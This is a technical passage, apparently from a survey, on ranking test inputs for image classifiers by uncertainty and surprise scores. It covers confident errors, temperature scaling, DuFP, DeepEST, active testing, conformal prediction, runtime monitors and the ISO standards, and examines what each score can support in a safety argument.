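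The mechanism still fails often enough to matter. Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884, while a score based on how common the activations were in training, much like LSA, reached 0.926. They attribute the 0.042 difference mainly to unfamiliar images landing where softmax confidence is high. They attribute the remaining 0.074 between the second score and a perfect AUROC of 1 to feature overlap, in which familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same activations in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for 0.175 and unfamiliar images landing in high-confidence regions for only 0.020.

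Feature overlap therefore limits surprise scores as well as softmax scores. The estimate of 0.074 assumes that the density score uses all the information in the activations, so a better score might lower the estimate. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed almost no overlap, but their tests used different datasets.

A softmax score can flag an unfamiliar image only if the image's activations in the last hidden layer are closer to a decision boundary than those of most training images. A density score can flag the image wherever its activations fall outside the training clusters. Pearce and colleagues tested whether these scores could identify images from unrelated datasets, but not whether they could find misclassified images from the familiar dataset. They also warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

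### Adding confident errors to a test set

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether selection methods find confident errors. They used two networks for each of five datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs. A genetic algorithm repeatedly altered the contrast, brightness, blur and noise of ordinary images, keeping the changes that brought an image closer to a chosen goal.

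Some images were made to produce confident errors, meaning a wrong prediction with an output above 0.95, or above 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Others were made so that the network classifies them correctly but with two classes almost tied. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these nearly tied images had a top output of at most 0.5 and a probability margin of at most 0.01.

Hu and colleagues added one kind of input at a time to the original test set, and the number added equalled the labelling budget. The table shows averages over the ten networks for a budget of 10%. The first three results columns show test relative coverage, which is the number of errors found divided by the number of errors present or the budget, whichever is smaller.

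| Method | Original images | Uncertain correct images added | Confident errors added | Share of added errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| One minus the maximum output | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

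The softmax scores found essentially none of the added errors, while random selection found 9%, as expected when the budget covers one image in eleven. The design made the softmax result almost inevitable, because the algorithm selected images for their high outputs. The dropout result is more informative, because switching off random neurons could have changed these predictions but rarely did.

The softmax scores still found ordinary errors after Hu and colleagues added confident ones. The VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 861 of the original 10,000 images, and one minus the maximum output found 456 of them (53%). With the confident errors added, the same score found about 460 errors. Its coverage fell from 0.53 to 0.46 only because the set then contained more errors.

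DSA's result is harder to explain. On the same network, it originally found about 353 errors. With the confident errors added, it found about 170, of which about 100 were added and only 70 were ordinary. But DSA compares each image only with the training data, so adding test images shouldn't change the order of the original ones. The 100 added images could have displaced at most 100 ordinary errors, which should have left about 250. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added images change the distances between the test and training data, but they can't change those distances for the original images. The result is weak evidence that surprise fails on confident errors.

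TestRank, a method that learns from labelled examples, found 14% of the added errors on average, the largest share. Most of that average comes from one SVHN network, where it found 87%. On the other nine networks it averaged 6%, which is worse than random selection.

The uncertain correct images hurt the softmax scores more. The result for one minus the maximum output fell from 0.70 to 0.09, a drop of 86.85%. These images are almost exact ties, so a tester who ranks inputs by closeness to the boundary in output space would use nearly the whole budget on correct predictions. The abstracts of this study and of its journal version, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, give the 86.85% figure just after mentioning both kinds of image, but it doesn't apply to confident errors.

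The paper's figure for the average drop in coverage from confident errors, 39.80%, is less reliable because it is calculated from original coverages of 0.76 for TestRank and 0.93 for another method, MCP, whereas the paper's earlier results give 0.25 and 0.47. With the earlier figures, TestRank's coverage rises when confident errors are present.

Hu and colleagues describe the added errors as far from the decision boundary, but they selected the errors by softmax output and did not measure distance. They also created these errors artificially, so the experiment can't show how common confident errors are in practice.

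### How common are they?

The share of errors that a network makes with high confidence depends on the network and the data, and few studies report it directly. It can't be calculated from APFD or AUROC, because both average over the whole ranking. A tester with a labelled sample can calculate it as the fraction of errors whose top output exceeds a level such as 0.99.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compared scores meant to identify which predictions a person should check in malware detection, where new programs appear every month. On one dataset, the 400 programs ranked most uncertain each month included, on average, no more than a third of that month's errors, whichever score was used. This may partly reflect the limit of 400, since no score could include more than a third of the errors in a month with 1,200. But the study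 also found that some methods were wrong most often where they were most confident.

Withholding the uncertain predictions could also make the remaining ones worse. In nine of the 16 results for that dataset, it lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 fell because withholding removed correct detections faster than errors.

Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern on images. They took an ImageNet network with 88.76% accuracy and mixed its test images with images from classes outside its label set. They then kept a smaller and smaller share of its predictions, choosing the most confident, which should have steadily lowered the error rate. With softmax scores, the error rate instead rose sharply when few predictions were left, almost to that of the whole mixture. The logit margin and a nearest-neighbour score did not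 show this rise, so those errors ranked among the most confident predictions by softmax score but not by every score.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfident outputs is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before softmax. Developers choose $T$ on labelled data so that outputs match accuracy more closely on average. With two classes and a logit gap of $g$, the top output becomes

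$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

The scaled output still rises with the gap $g$ at any temperature $T$. Suppose a correct input has a gap of 2 and an error has a gap of 8. At $T = 1$, their outputs are 0.88 and 0.9997. At $T = 4$, they are 0.62 and 0.88. The outputs are less confident, but the tester still labels the two inputs in the same order. Temperature scaling can make a fixed threshold more useful, but it cannot move a confident error up a two-class ranking.

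With more than two classes, changing the temperature can reorder inputs by their top output, because that output depends on the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. Suppose a four-class network has gaps of 4, 20 and 20 for input M, and 6, 6 and 6 for input N.

| Temperature | Top output for M | Top output for N | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.993 | M |
| 4 | 0.724 | 0.599 | N |

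A higher temperature gives more weight to N's many competing classes with moderate scores, although M is closer to a tie. Liang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four overlapping classes and the best possible linear classifier. Multiplying its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 changed none of the predictions, but it did change how well the softmax scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a finding that recent calibration methods can worsen this separation.

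Reordering inputs by changing the temperature doesn't necessarily help with confident errors. If a misclassified input has larger logit gaps than a correctly classified one at every position, from the nearest rival class to the most distant, its top softmax output is higher at every temperature. Changing the temperature also doesn't solve the problem that Hein and colleagues identified. If we divide the logits by 10, $\alpha$ only has to be about ten times as large to produce the same confidence.

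### Borrowing information from neighbours and features

A correction that adjusts each input separately can change how inputs are ranked by uncertainty, even when there are only two classes. Li and colleagues describe two such methods, nearest-neighbour smoothing (NNS) and FAST, as ways to calibrate uncertainty.

NNS mixes the network's output for an input with its outputs for the inputs that have the most similar activations. Suppose an image has outputs of (0.98, 0.02), its neighbours average (0.40, 0.60), and the method gives both equal weight. The smoothed output is (0.69, 0.31), so the image moves up the labelling list. Smoothing helps when a confident error has neighbours that the network classifies differently. If the network misclassifies a whole cluster of barred 7s as 2s, the neighbours are misclassified too, and smoothing barely changes the output.

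FAST assumes that some activations add noise that makes the network overconfident. It estimates how much each feature contributes to correct predictions, removes the less useful ones and recomputes the softmax outputs. The network should then be less confident in errors that depend on a noisy feature. But water helped the network recognize boats in training, so FAST would probably keep that feature, and the network would still confidently label the car beside the lake a boat. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, FAST did worse on average than the ordinary softmax scores. NNS had a slightly higher average APFD than any of those scores, but a worse average rank than the best of them.

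### How DuFP combines two scores

DuFP, Li and colleagues' own method, adds a separate score for unfamiliarity instead of correcting the softmax outputs. It computes this score from the last hidden layer's activation vectors, each rescaled to length one. It groups the training vectors by their correct labels, while the surprise scores group them by the network's predictions.

The method first estimates how common activations like the new input's are in each class. For class $c$, it finds the distance $r_c$ from the new input to the $k_c$-th nearest training vector in that class. A short distance means that the class is dense there. In a space with $d$ dimensions,

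$$\hat{f}(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c^{\,d}}$$

$V_d$ is a constant for the volume of a ball, and $\eta$ is the share of each class that counts as neighbours, so $k_c$ is larger for larger classes. Li and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.3 divided by the square root of the training set's size. Fashion-MNIST has 6,000 training images in each class, so $r_c$ is the distance to about the seventh nearest image.

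The ambiguity score compares the predicted class $\hat{c}$ with its strongest rival $c^*$. Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities, and the score is the rival's probability divided by the predicted class's. If the classes are equally common, this equals

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \left(\frac{r_{\hat{c}}}{r_{c^*}}\right)^{d}$$

The ratio resembles DSA, but DuFP measures the distance to the rival class from the new input, so it can distinguish an input that has moved towards that class from one that has moved away.

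The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class, so it depends only on $r_{\hat{c}}$. It is high when the input lies far from the training examples of that class, even if every other class is farther away.

DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores and rescales each so that the test set runs from 0 to 1. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\,\tilde{s}_{\text{amb}} + \lambda\,\tilde{s}_{\text{atyp}}$$

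The default $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose a test set contains just these four inputs, from equally common classes:

| Input | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct input | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input between two classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Input far from both classes | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.37 |
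| Error inside the wrong cluster | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second term is meant to raise the third input's final score above what ambiguity alone would give, and it does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two moons, a standard test case made of two interlocking crescents of points. Ambiguity alone is high between the crescents but low in empty areas far from the boundary, where atypicality is high. Atypicality alone is too low near the boundary. The weighted sum of the two is low only on the crescents.

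Two moons is also the kind of two-dimensional picture that Pearce and colleagues warn about. In an image network, unfamiliar inputs often land near a boundary or on top of a training cluster, not in the empty areas the picture emphasizes. Pearce and colleagues also found that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller activations, so rescaling every activation vector to length one may discard useful evidence.

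### The choice of weight, and what DuFP misses

Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by holding back 10% of the training data as a labelled validation set and trying values from 0 to 1. Performance usually rose as they added some atypicality, then fell as they added more, so the combination worked better than either score alone. Most of the useful information came from ambiguity. For ImageNet-100, the same procedure gave a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, which they attribute to the dataset having many classes with few examples each.

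The other settings mattered less. Varying the constant in $\eta$ from 0.1 to 3 changed APFD by at most 2%, and the nearest-neighbour density estimate did better than four alternatives.

The validation set is a questionable basis for choosing the weight for shifted data. It comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains few of the unfamiliar inputs that atypicality is meant to catch. Li and colleagues also used existing networks without further training, which had probably already learned from the held-out images. A tester who expects a particular kind of shift would do better to choose the weight using a small labelled sample of data with that shift.

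The effective weight also depends on the rest of the test set, because the rescaling uses the highest and lowest scores. If one extremely unfamiliar input doubles the range of the atypicality scores, differences in atypicality between all the other inputs count half as much, which can change their order even though their original scores are the same.

DuFP ranked errors better than the softmax scores throughout the benchmark, but Li and colleagues do not report how many of the errors it moved up were confident. Some of the gain could come from ordering uncertain inputs better. The fourth row of the example shows an error that DuFP cannot distinguish from the correct input in the first row. Both inputs are equally close to the predicted class and equally far from the rival, so they have the same final score for every $\lambda$.

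## What can a safety argument conclude from the scores?

Labelling the highest-scoring inputs shows a tester how the network performs on those inputs. A safety argument also has to cover unlabelled inputs and those the network will receive in use. It does this through assurance claims, which are statements about a system's safety or reliability that evidence is meant to support. A score can contribute to at least four such claims, and each needs different evidence.

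| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a score supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing found errors efficiently | Labels for the chosen inputs and for a random sample | An order in which to label |
| Testing covered the boundary adequately | A definition of the boundary region, tests spread across it, and correct labels | Inputs on which the network is close to changing its answer, if the score tracks that |
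| The failure rate is below a limit | Labels for inputs drawn with known probabilities from the conditions of use | A way to divide the labelling budget |
| A runtime monitor will catch failures | Failures and normal operation of the whole system, with the time of each alarm | The signal that sets off the alarm |

### Why a prioritized sample is biased

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs have high scores and 9,000 have low scores. The tester labels 100 random inputs from each group and finds 40 errors in the high-scoring group and 1 in the low-scoring group. That makes 41 errors in 200 labels, or 20.5%. This is a poor estimate for the whole set, because high-scoring inputs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the set. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of the set corrects the estimate:

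$$0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.049$$

The estimated error rate is 4.9%, less than a quarter of the raw figure. This estimate also supports the claim about efficiency, because labelling 100 inputs at random from the whole set would reveal about 5 errors, and the high-scoring group yielded about eight times as many.

The low-scoring group contributes 0.9 percentage points to the estimate, all from one observed error. The estimate would have been 4.0% if the sample from that group had contained no errors, and 5.8% if it had contained two. With 1 error in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the group of 9,000 could plausibly contain anywhere from 2 to 490 errors.

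Weighting works only if every input had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the tester labels only the 200 highest-scoring inputs, the lower-scoring inputs have no chance of selection, and the labels are compatible with any error rate among them.

A good score makes the weighted estimate more precise. If the true error rates are 40% and 1%, its standard error is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.5 for 200 labels drawn at random from the whole set. Random sampling would need about 450 labels to do as well. If the score is useless and both groups have an error rate of 4.9%, the standard error rises to 2.0, which is worse than random sampling. The estimate is unbiased in both cases, so it is valid even if the tester doesn't trust the score.

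### Choosing by score and correcting the estimate

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) develops this idea into DeepEST, a method that selects many inputs the network gets wrong and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The tester labels one input at a time, starting with a random one. Each later draw has an 80% chance of favouring suspicious inputs and a 20% chance of being random. The tester can judge suspicion by low softmax confidence, by the surprise scores DSA or LSA, or by a combination of confidence and DSA.

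At step $k$, the tester draws input $i$ with probability $q_{k,i}$ and estimates the error rate as

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in s_k} y_j + \frac{y_i}{q_{k,i}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $s_k$ is the set of inputs already labelled, and $y$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The final estimate averages the results of all steps. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and an error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection at some step, ten times its chance in a uniform random draw. If it is selected, the formula counts it as 1,000 errors instead of 10,000. Giving less weight to errors that are more likely to be selected removes the bias.

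The random draws give even the least suspicious input a chance of selection, about 0.2 in 10,000. The estimated error rate is right on average, but a single confident error can distort it badly. If the tester draws an error that had this chance of selection, it counts as 50,000 errors. Dividing by $N$ gives 5, and averaging over 200 steps adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.5 points for one error in an ordinary random sample of 200.

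Guerriero and colleagues tested the method on five combinations of network and dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions for each. The table compares two versions of DeepEST with simple random sampling. The last two columns show each version's mean squared error divided by that of random sampling, so values below 1 mean that DeepEST's estimate was more precise.

| Network and dataset | Errors found, random | Errors found, confidence | Errors found, combined | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, combined |
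|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

On all five networks, the confidence version found the most errors but estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling did. The combined version found fewer errors and gave better estimates on three. So the best score for finding errors was not the best for estimating how many there are. Thirty repetitions are too few to conclude much from a ratio like 1.2, but a ratio of 7.2 is a large loss of precision.

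The abstract's claim of 5 to 30 times more errors applies to the most accurate networks. On CIFAR-100, even the confidence version found only 2.3 times as many errors as random sampling.

Random sampling can miss errors entirely when they are rare. With a small labelling budget on the ConvNet5 network, which is 99.05% accurate, 18 of the 30 random samples contained no errors and so gave an accuracy estimate of 100%. DeepEST's confidence version levelled off on the same network as the budget grew, and the DSA version overtook it at 400 and 800 labels. Guerriero and colleagues attribute this to the remaining errors, which had high confidence and so were unlikely to be selected.

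### Active testing

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name "active testing". *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) defines the aim as estimating a fixed network's average loss more accurately than random sampling would with the same number of labels. If a classifier's loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, its average loss is its error rate.

Ideally, the tester would select each input with a probability proportional to its loss. Suppose the network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 inputs and the tester could draw only from those, each with a probability of 1/500. The first label would count as 500 errors, and dividing by 10,000 would give exactly 5%. *Active Testing* (2021) confirmed this in an experiment that used the true losses to choose the sample. In practice, the tester has to predict the losses with the network's own outputs or with a separate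 model, called a surrogate.

In tests with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *Active Testing* found that error estimates improved when the ensemble of surrogates was more varied or more like the tested network. Without the correction for selection probabilities, the estimates were clearly too high. Entropy was also a better guide than mutual information, which measures disagreement between the models and so ignores ambiguity they all agree on. Ignoring that ambiguity makes sense when choosing training data, because further training can't remove it, but it still causes errors, so a tester estimating the error rate has to count it.

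*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the corrected estimate and the estimate from random sampling are both unbiased, so any advantage must come from lower variance. A sample chosen by DeepGini can give a tighter estimate than a random sample of the same size, but having harder inputs doesn't in itself make it more trustworthy evidence.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes a newer method that reduces the variance by using predictions as well as by choosing the sample. The tester uses a second model, which takes little compute, to predict the loss on every input, then uses the labels to correct the average. If the second model predicts an error rate of 5% for the whole set and the weighted labels show that this is 0.5 percentage points too low, the corrected estimate is 5.5%. This changes which inputs are worth labelling, because the tester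 now needs to find where the second model's predictions are wrong rather than where the network is wrong.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* also proves that its estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, so a tester can compute confidence intervals. These intervals are only approximately valid for a finite sample. They are harder to rely on in a safety argument about very rare errors, because a sample of a few hundred may contain none of the confident errors that determine the result.

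### How many labels a low failure rate needs

The number of labels needed to bound a low error rate follows from a short calculation. If an error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random inputs contain no errors is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs a sample in which a rate of 0.1% would produce no errors at most 5% of the time:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

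The tester needs to label about 3,000 random inputs from the low-scoring group and find no errors. If there is one error, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 labels. If the claim covers only the group's 9,000 inputs in the set, and not future inputs like them, about 2,300 labels without an error are enough, because that is a quarter of the group. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million labels without an error.

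Further scores can't reduce these numbers by themselves. The tester might use surprise to split the low-scoring inputs into a more suspicious group and a less suspicious one, then label more of the first. But most of the inputs would be in the less suspicious group, and bounding its error rate would still require labeling thousands of randomly chosen inputs.

The calculation also assumes a fixed network. If developers find an error and retrain, the earlier labels remain correct, but the new network may classify those inputs differently. Running it on the same 3,000 inputs takes little compute, but if developers used those inputs to choose or adjust the new version, they need new ones to get independent evidence.

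### Declining to answer

Labelling the low-scoring group matters most in selective prediction, where a system acts only on low-scoring inputs and passes the rest to a person. Its performance is measured by the share of inputs the system accepts and the error rate among them. In the example, the system accepts 90% of inputs, with an estimated error rate of 1%. That estimate comes from only 100 labels, so its 95% upper limit is about 4.7%. With 3,000 labels and no errors, the limit would be 0.1%.

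The guarantee requires the tester to choose the score threshold before looking at those labels. If the tester instead tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most favourable, it may look safe only by luck. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a wrong claim equally among the 20 thresholds. The tester then needs about 6,000 error-free labels, rather than about 3,000, at whichever threshold they pick.

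Conformal prediction, introduced earlier, gives a set of classes instead of a single answer. In its simplest form, the tester labels $n$ calibration inputs and computes one minus the softmax output of the correct class for each. The values are then sorted from smallest to largest. To include the correct class with probability $1-\alpha$, the tester takes the value at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\hat{q}$. The set for a new input is

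$$\{\,j : 1 - p_j(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

For instance, with 999 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest value. If a new input comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the values, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the threshold. This probability holds even if the softmax outputs are inaccurate, though poor outputs make the sets larger or less informative.

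If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every class with an output of at least 0.15. Outputs of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) give a set of two classes, so the system can detect that the answer is in doubt. Outputs of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give only the first class, even if that class is wrong. A confident error therefore looks the same as a confident correct answer, as it does in every ranking by softmax uncertainty.

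The 90% is also an average over all inputs. It would hold if the sets contained the correct class for 99% of the 9,000 low-scoring inputs and only 9% of the 1,000 high-scoring ones. It also describes only how often the correct class is in the set, not how often the system's eventual action is right. An emergency brake must either act or not act, so its designers must still decide what it does when the set contains both "pedestrian" and "shadow".

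### Distribution shift

Selective and conformal guarantees rely on new inputs coming from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose the share of high-scoring inputs rises from 10% to 30% after deployment, while the error rates within the high- and low-scoring groups stay at 40% and 1%. The overall error rate then rises from 4.9% to 12.7%. The tester can detect this change from the scores, without any labels, and update the weight given to each group's error rate.

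A change within the low-scoring group is harder to notice. Suppose the system's error rate on accepted inputs was within its 0.1% limit during testing. The system is then used in a country where 2% of accepted inputs are 7s with a bar through them, which the network confidently reads as 2s. The error rate rises to about 2.1%, over 20 times the limit, but the share of inputs accepted may barely change. Unless surprise scores reveal the new digits, someone has to keep labelling a random sample of accepted inputs during operation to detect the errors.

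### Testing the boundary adequately

Adequate boundary testing is harder to define than a failure rate. A network with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes that might share a boundary, and the 1,000 most uncertain inputs could nearly all be confusions between cats and dogs, with none between lorries and ships. A tester can check this by counting how often each pair of classes gets the two highest scores among the labelled inputs. But the count covers only the parts of the boundary where the unlabelled set contains inputs, and correct answers there don't show that the learned boundary is in the right place elsewhere.

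*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to predict how many kinds of fault a test set can reveal before anyone labels it. Following Aghababaeyan and colleagues, it defines a fault as a group of misclassified inputs with similar features. A test set's fault detection rate is the share of these groups from which it contains at least one input.

The method works in four steps:

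1. Group the network's errors on its training data into faults.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, of different sizes, and compute each one's fault detection rate and its score on an adequacy measure.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the fault detection rate from the adequacy score.
4. Compute the adequacy score of the unlabelled test set and read its predicted fault detection rate from the curve.

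Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared four adequacy measures on eight combinations of network and image dataset, including ImageNet. Two are versions of surprise coverage, one based on DSA and the other on LSA. The third, input distribution coverage, divides a compressed description of the images into regions and measures how thoroughly the tests cover combinations of them. The fourth, mutation score, measures how many slightly damaged copies of the network the tests distinguish from the original, class by class.

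| Adequacy measure | $R^2$, actual against predicted | Slope | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 1.23 | 0.09 |
| DSA surprise coverage | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.81 to 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 to 0.99 | 1.10 to 1.62 | 0.18 |
| LSA surprise coverage | 0.79 to 0.99 | 1.48 to 8.32 | n/a |

A slope of 1 means that predictions are right on average, and a higher slope means that predictions are too low. The prediction error is the root mean square difference between predicted and actual rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. If DSA surprise coverage predicts a rate of 0.70, an actual rate of 0.53 or 0.87 would not be unusual. LSA coverage did much worse, and on two networks the actual rates were around eight times the predicted ones.

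The mutation score uses damaged copies of the network as artificial faults, but the faults that the method is meant to predict come from the network's real errors on training data. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that the relation between mutation score and fault detection rate differed greatly between networks. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of 0.2 on one network and 0.8 on another, so a tester has to fit a new curve for each network.

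A rule such as "stop testing at 80% surprise coverage" would also have no consistent meaning, because for two networks, training subsets that revealed nearly every fault covered less than 40% of the DSA intervals.

Much of the scores' predictive power may come from the size of the test set. A larger random set covers more intervals, distinguishes more damaged copies of the network and contains examples of more faults. One version of the mutation score averages over inputs, so it doesn't grow with the set, and its correlation with fault detection was below 0.1. Predicting the fault detection rate from the number of inputs alone would help test this explanation.

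The method also can't identify a new kind of fault, because it assigns each error on the test data to the most similar group of training errors. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that training and test data have similar distributions, and say that developers should retrain first if a shift has made the network inaccurate. But a shift could introduce a rare failure, like the barred 7s, without lowering overall accuracy much. A high predicted rate is therefore evidence that the tests would expose the kinds of error already present in training, but not that they cover the decision boundary, which the method doesn't measure.

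### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor computes a score while the system operates and triggers a response when the score is too high. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested uncertainty scores from Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles for this purpose in simulated driving. The ensembles detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms. They did so even with relatively few models, which makes them fast enough to run during driving.

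This is encouraging evidence about system failures, which differ from misclassified inputs. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. One miss rarely matters, because the next picture comes a tenth of a second later, but 20 misses in a row leave the pedestrian undetected for two seconds. Such a run is more likely than it would be if misses were independent, when it would almost never happen, because successive pictures are nearly identical and a network that misses a pedestrian in one is likely to miss them in the next. The error rate per picture therefore doesn't determine how often the car fails. A car can also fail without any single large error, for example when many small steering errors gradually take it out of its lane.

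False alarms also add up over time. At ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 pictures would interrupt the car every 100 seconds on average. Designers can require several high scores in a row before the alarm sounds, but that leaves less time to respond.

A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures needs about 59 independent failures, all detected in time. For a 1% limit, the tester needs about 300. Engineers can produce that many far more easily in simulation than on the road, but the claim then holds only for failures like the simulated ones. The test has to count late alarms as misses, because even a correct alarm may be too late to help if it comes half a second before a collision.

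### What the standards ask for

International guidance treats scores as one part of a larger argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), is a technical report on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Its tables list boundary value analysis as applicable only to AI that can comply with existing functional safety standards. Networks learned from data usually fall into another class, so the tables generally don't support ranking their inputs by closeness to the decision boundary. The chapter on testing those networks warns that they lack the match between problem structure and code structure that makes ordinary software testing efficient.

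The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards decides how much testing is enough much like the 3,000-label calculation does. It derives the size and coverage of the test set from target failure rates and confidence intervals. For networks with complex inputs, it offers only a statistical upper limit on the error rate, not a hard one, and it states the key assumption that test data resemble the data met in operation. It also suggests making rare but dangerous events more common in the data, in proportion to their risk. A tester who does this has to reweight the results before quoting a failure rate, just as with a sample chosen by score.

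The report recognizes softmax outputs, dropout and ensembles as uncertainty measures for runtime monitors, but says that confidence needs careful calibration and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. It also says that checking for disagreement between two systems trained on the same data is unlikely to establish whether the tests cover every identified risk, and that an argument relying on redundant networks has to address the failures they share.

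ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build an assurance claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO's August 2024 draft has separate sections on quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, safety requirements for managing uncertainty, testing of AI components, and safety measures during operation. A ranking of test inputs could therefore contribute to one section without resolving the questions in the others.

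ISO marked the vehicle document for revision in February 2026, and TR 5469 is due to be replaced by ISO/IEC's TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026. Developers are meant to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards, according to the German project listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*.

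### Scores as supporting evidence

Scores are most useful in a safety argument when it concerns how developers looked for errors. If softmax uncertainty finds eight times as many errors per label as random selection, developers who ignore it waste labels that could have revealed a fault. The errors also give developers something to investigate, such as a type of image that the network handles badly. If the selection probabilities are known, the same labels can also help estimate the failure rate.

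Fixing the errors that a score finds can make the remaining inputs look safer than they are. Suppose developers retrain the network in the example until it makes no errors in the high-scoring group, while the low-scoring group stays the same. The estimated error rate falls from 4.9% to 0.9%. But the score failed to flag any of the roughly 90 errors that remain, so a second round of testing with the same score could find none of them.

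If softmax uncertainty both selects the tests and triggers the runtime monitor, a confident error can escape both. A safety argument that counts the tests and the monitor as two independent protections would overstate the system's safety. Using a surprise score for either the tests or the monitor would catch some of these errors, but it would not catch a car beside a lake that the network mistakes for a boat.

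Scores are reasonable evidence that testers searched well, and a sound way to choose which inputs to label if the failure-rate estimate is weighted to correct for that choice. They can't replace a random sample of the low-scoring inputs. Even if the score measures distance perfectly, finding no errors among the inputs nearest the boundary doesn't support any limit on the failure rate. If testers instead label 3,000 random inputs that the system would accept and find no errors, that supports a limit of 0.1% for inputs from the same source, whatever the score measures.
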